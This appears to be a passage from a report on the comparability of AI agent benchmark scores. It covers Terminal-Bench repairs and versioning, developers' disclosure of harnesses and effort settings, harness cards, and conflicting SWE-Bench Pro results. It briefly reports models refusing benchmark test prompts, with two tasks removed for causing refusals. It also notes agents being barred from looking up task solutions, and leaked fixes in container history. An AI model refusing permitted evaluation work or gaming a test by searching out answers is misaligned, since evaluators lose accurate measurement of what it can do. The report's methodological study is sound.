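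Terminal-Bench 3.0 still gives agents internet access because its maintainers wanted them to have all their usual tools. The prompt now states the time limit and forbids agents from looking for solutions to the specific task. The maintainers call this ban surprisingly effective, but don't publish a comparison with and without it.

### How repairs changed the Terminal-Bench ranking

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues used three AI agents to find and check defects. The first collected task files, logs and user reports. The second classified each defect and proposed a repair, and the third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. Human maintainers then decided what to change.

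The last step was important because the agents raised many false alarms. The maintainers repaired only 57% of the tasks the agents flagged, and the agents missed 29% of the tasks that the maintainers repaired.

In 16 of the repaired tasks, the instruction did not match the tests. Twelve tasks had stopped working properly because packages, websites or other outside resources had changed, and eight had problems with their containers or resource limits. Some tasks had more than one defect.

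Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 systems on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, and rose three places. The two weakest systems scored slightly lower on version 2.1. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them helped strong systems more than weak ones, which could rarely solve them even after the repairs.

Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The table shows these tasks and `overfull-hbox`, which had the largest drop. Each figure is an average over all the systems.

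| Task | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | 5.0 | 69.2 |
| `polyglot-rust-c` | 5.0 | 66.7 |
| `torch-tensor-parallelism` | 15.0 | 66.7 |
| `sam-cell-seg` | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| `overfull-hbox` | 53.3 | 36.7 |

The old grader had often rejected valid solutions to the first five. On `overfull-hbox`, it had accepted wrong answers because a faulty container build left it without the correct text for comparison.

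The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958. This measure is 1 when the order is identical. If d is the number of places a system moves and n the number of systems, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

With 19 systems, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48. For example, twelve systems could each have moved two places. The high correlation shows that strong systems generally stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but it doesn't show that the order of closely ranked systems is reliable.

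Z.ai had already published a different repair, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. When a test checked something the instruction didn't mention, Z.ai added it to the instruction, while version 2.1 more often changed the test to accept other correct solutions. Buchanan and colleagues argue that Z.ai's approach gives the agent part of the answer. For Claude Code, Z.ai also added a warning to five tasks saying that the model couldn't read images. Scores on Verified and 2.1 therefore come from different benchmarks, even for tasks that both teams repaired.

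### Rerun, regrade or reuse

With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench introduced a numbering scheme that tells evaluators what to do with old results:

| Part of the version number that increases | Example of a change | Action |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | New tasks, prompts, tools or resource limits | Rerun the agents |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | A grader that rejected valid answers | Regrade the saved work |
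| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Corrected documentation | Reuse the old scores |

A benchmark change requires a new run if it could have affected the agent's work. If the maintainers rewrite an instruction, an agent may take a different approach, so they need to run it again. If they correct only the grader, they can regrade the agent's saved output files without calling the model again.

Version 4.0 needed a new major version number because it changed the resource limits and the task set. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Of the eight, two no longer distinguished between current models, two caused models to refuse, two had solutions online, and two had quality or compatibility problems. Rankings that include models from November 2026 still use version 4.0.

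Published scores show why the version number is necessary. Running in Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0, equivalent to solving 25 of its 74 tasks. OpenAI later listed the model at 44.5% on version 4.0. If all eight removed tasks had been among its failures, removing them would have raised its score only to 25/66, or 37.9%. The other 6.6 points must have come from something else, such as the longer time limits, the repaired tasks, chance or a different system set-up.

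### What developers disclose with a new model

Model announcements combine scores from many evaluations, and their notes don't always describe the same settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The table lists each model but has no column for its harness. OpenAI says it ran its own models in its research environment or through its public API, and that production ChatGPT may behave slightly differently.

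OpenAI also reports the highest score at any effort level. Like choosing the best of several harnesses, this can make random variation look like improvement. Scores on different benchmarks may also come from different effort settings, so no single setting necessarily achieves all the results in the table.

Some notes are more specific. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary code and test files. OpenAI published the instruction, which resembles part of the Codex prompt, and said it hadn't optimized the wording for the test. Readers can reproduce this setting, but can't tell how much the instruction added to the score.

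The table in *Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports scores at each model's highest available effort unless a note says otherwise. For the evaluation methods, it refers readers to a system card. The exceptions can affect comparisons. On FrontierCode 2.0, for example, Fable 5.2's score comes from "xhigh" effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon's comes from medium effort.

The two companies also published different scores for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1. OpenAI reported 64.6%, while Anthropic reported 68.1% in a later table. Both list Claude Fable 5.1 at 52.6%. Anthropic gave its competitor's model the higher score, so deliberate favoritism is unlikely to explain the difference, but neither table includes an explanation.

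Safeguards can also affect scores. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on for most results. In normal use, these safeguards send some cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker Claude model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside evaluations of the earlier Fable 5 that were incomplete because the model refused test prompts or the safeguards passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. A score from a run with safeguards on measures the combined system that customers use, and may understate what Fable can do alone.

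The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) details its network, version-history and grading rules for SWE-Bench Pro, but its comparison is unusual. It used the prompt from SWE-Bench Pro V2 with all 731 tasks from the original version, including those that Dan and colleagues had repaired or removed. Its scores therefore shouldn't appear in a table of V2 results. Sage S2.1 Flash and three competitors, including Claude Opus 5, ran in Claude Code, while the other models ran in OpenHands, so score differences between the two groups may reflect the harness as well as the model.

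*SWE-Serve* shows that a short description can be enough to work out how much run limits affect scores. It gives agents 350 steps or 210 minutes per task and stops individual commands after 120 seconds. It doesn't repeat runs that failed because of agent errors, exhausted limits or crashes caused by the agent's patch. Of 1,749 attempts by its 11 main systems, 42 hit the step or time limit and failed, so more time or steps could raise the average pass rate by at most 2.4 percentage points.

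### Proposals for standard disclosure

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" for every published agent score in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. The card has seven headings:

- **Execution:** the container and the limits on steps or time.
- **Tools:** their descriptions and error messages.
- **Context:** how the harness selects, compresses and remembers information.
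- **Scheduling:** the agent loop and the rules for retries.
- **Observability:** the logs and other records.
- **Verification:** checks for invalid output and other errors.
- **Governance:** permissions and any points where a person must approve an action.

The card would make differences between two systems easier to find, but it wouldn't show which one caused a gap in their scores. To identify the cause, Zhang and colleagues recommend using one harness for every model or testing each model in at least two harnesses. The second design needs at least two models and two harnesses, with all other settings fixed.

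In a larger version of the experiment, they ran three models in three harnesses, twice per combination, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Moving from the simplest harness to the most elaborate raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. The variance between harnesses averaged 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the 2.37 between models. They conclude that the harness can matter more than the model on long tasks.

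But the ratio depends heavily on their choices, because they selected models with similar scores on another leaderboard and deliberately made one harness very basic. Chance could also explain the differences between the models. With the typical run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, adjusted for 100 tasks and two runs, the scores of three equally good models would have an average variance of about 3.75, more than the 2.37 in this experiment. The ratio is therefore unreliable, although the harness effect is probably real.

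The same problem affects the count of ranking reversals. Two models changed places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. If the models were equally good, chance would produce an average of 4.5 reversals.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a standard harness would not make a card unnecessary, because any standard harness suits some models better than others and hides improvements that a different harness could bring. Critics say that customers buy the model and harness together. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is a good reason to test products, but that a ranking of models has to separate the two.

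A card for the agent harness gives readers only part of what they need, because none of its seven headings specifically covers the benchmark version, excluded tasks or the treatment of crashed runs. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) also concentrates on the model and harness. It reviews which settings 325 experiments reported, on the principle that a study must identify both the model and the harness before it can attribute a result to either.

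The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, covers the benchmark itself. Buchanan and colleagues explain that it has criteria for task validity (whether a task tests the intended ability) and outcome validity (whether the grade correctly shows success). Buchanan and colleagues based their Terminal-Bench audit on the checklist, but reduced the possible labels to a few defects with obvious repairs. A harness card could be complete even when the grader rejects correct answers, and comparisons on a sound benchmark can still be misleading if evaluators don't disclose the harness.

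### Two scores for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro

CAIS reports that GPT-5.4 solves 50.5% of SWE-Bench Pro, while Scale AI's leaderboard gives 59.1%. Both used the "xhigh" effort setting and a minimal harness, so the scores might look directly comparable. Their published settings are:

| Setting | CAIS | Scale AI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 731 public tasks | 731 public tasks |
| Agent harness | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent |
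| Turn limit | Not stated | 250 |
| Cost cap | Not stated | None |
| Task time limit | 100 minutes | Not stated |
| Container | 8 processors, 16 GB of memory | Not stated |
| Network | Main GitHub addresses blocked | Not stated |
| Version history | One new commit, with the old history hidden | Not stated |
| Time limit for grading tests | 100 minutes | Not stated |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 8.6-point gap. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.6 points, so the gap is 3.3 standard errors. The true standard error is probably smaller because both evaluators used the same tasks.

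The harness could explain some of the gap. CAIS tested GPT-5.4 in Codex under its own settings and got 54.7%, 4.2 points more than in Terminus-2. Terminus-2 may therefore hold the model back, but this result doesn't show how the model would do in mini-SWE-agent on CAIS's machines. OpenAI reported 57.7%, and the 3-point difference from CAIS's Codex result is small enough to be chance.

Leaked fixes are another possible explanation for the gap, because only CAIS says it hid the original history. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, cleaning the history lowered GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points. If Scale AI left the history in its containers, its result could be too high by a similar amount. However, adding 3.3 and 4.2 wouldn't validly explain the gap, because the numbers come from different harnesses and experiments.

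The uncertainty is greater when the question is whether GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6:

| Source | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5 | 56.7 | Claude by 6.2 points |
| Scale AI, mini-SWE-agent | 59.1 | 51.9 | GPT by 7.2 points |
| The developers' own figures | 57.7 | 53.4 | GPT by 4.3 points |

The more likely causes of this reversal are the harnesses, the time and turn limits, and Claude's effort setting. Leftover history can't easily explain it, because removing that history lowered Opus 4.6's score about twice as much as GPT-5.4's in the same study. Removing such a leak from Scale AI's containers would therefore probably increase GPT's lead.

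GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 4.6 in Scale AI's set-up and worse in CAIS's, so the published results do not establish which model is better at repairing software in general. Running both models in mini-SWE-agent with CAIS's containers and limits would show whether Terminus-2 caused the reversal.
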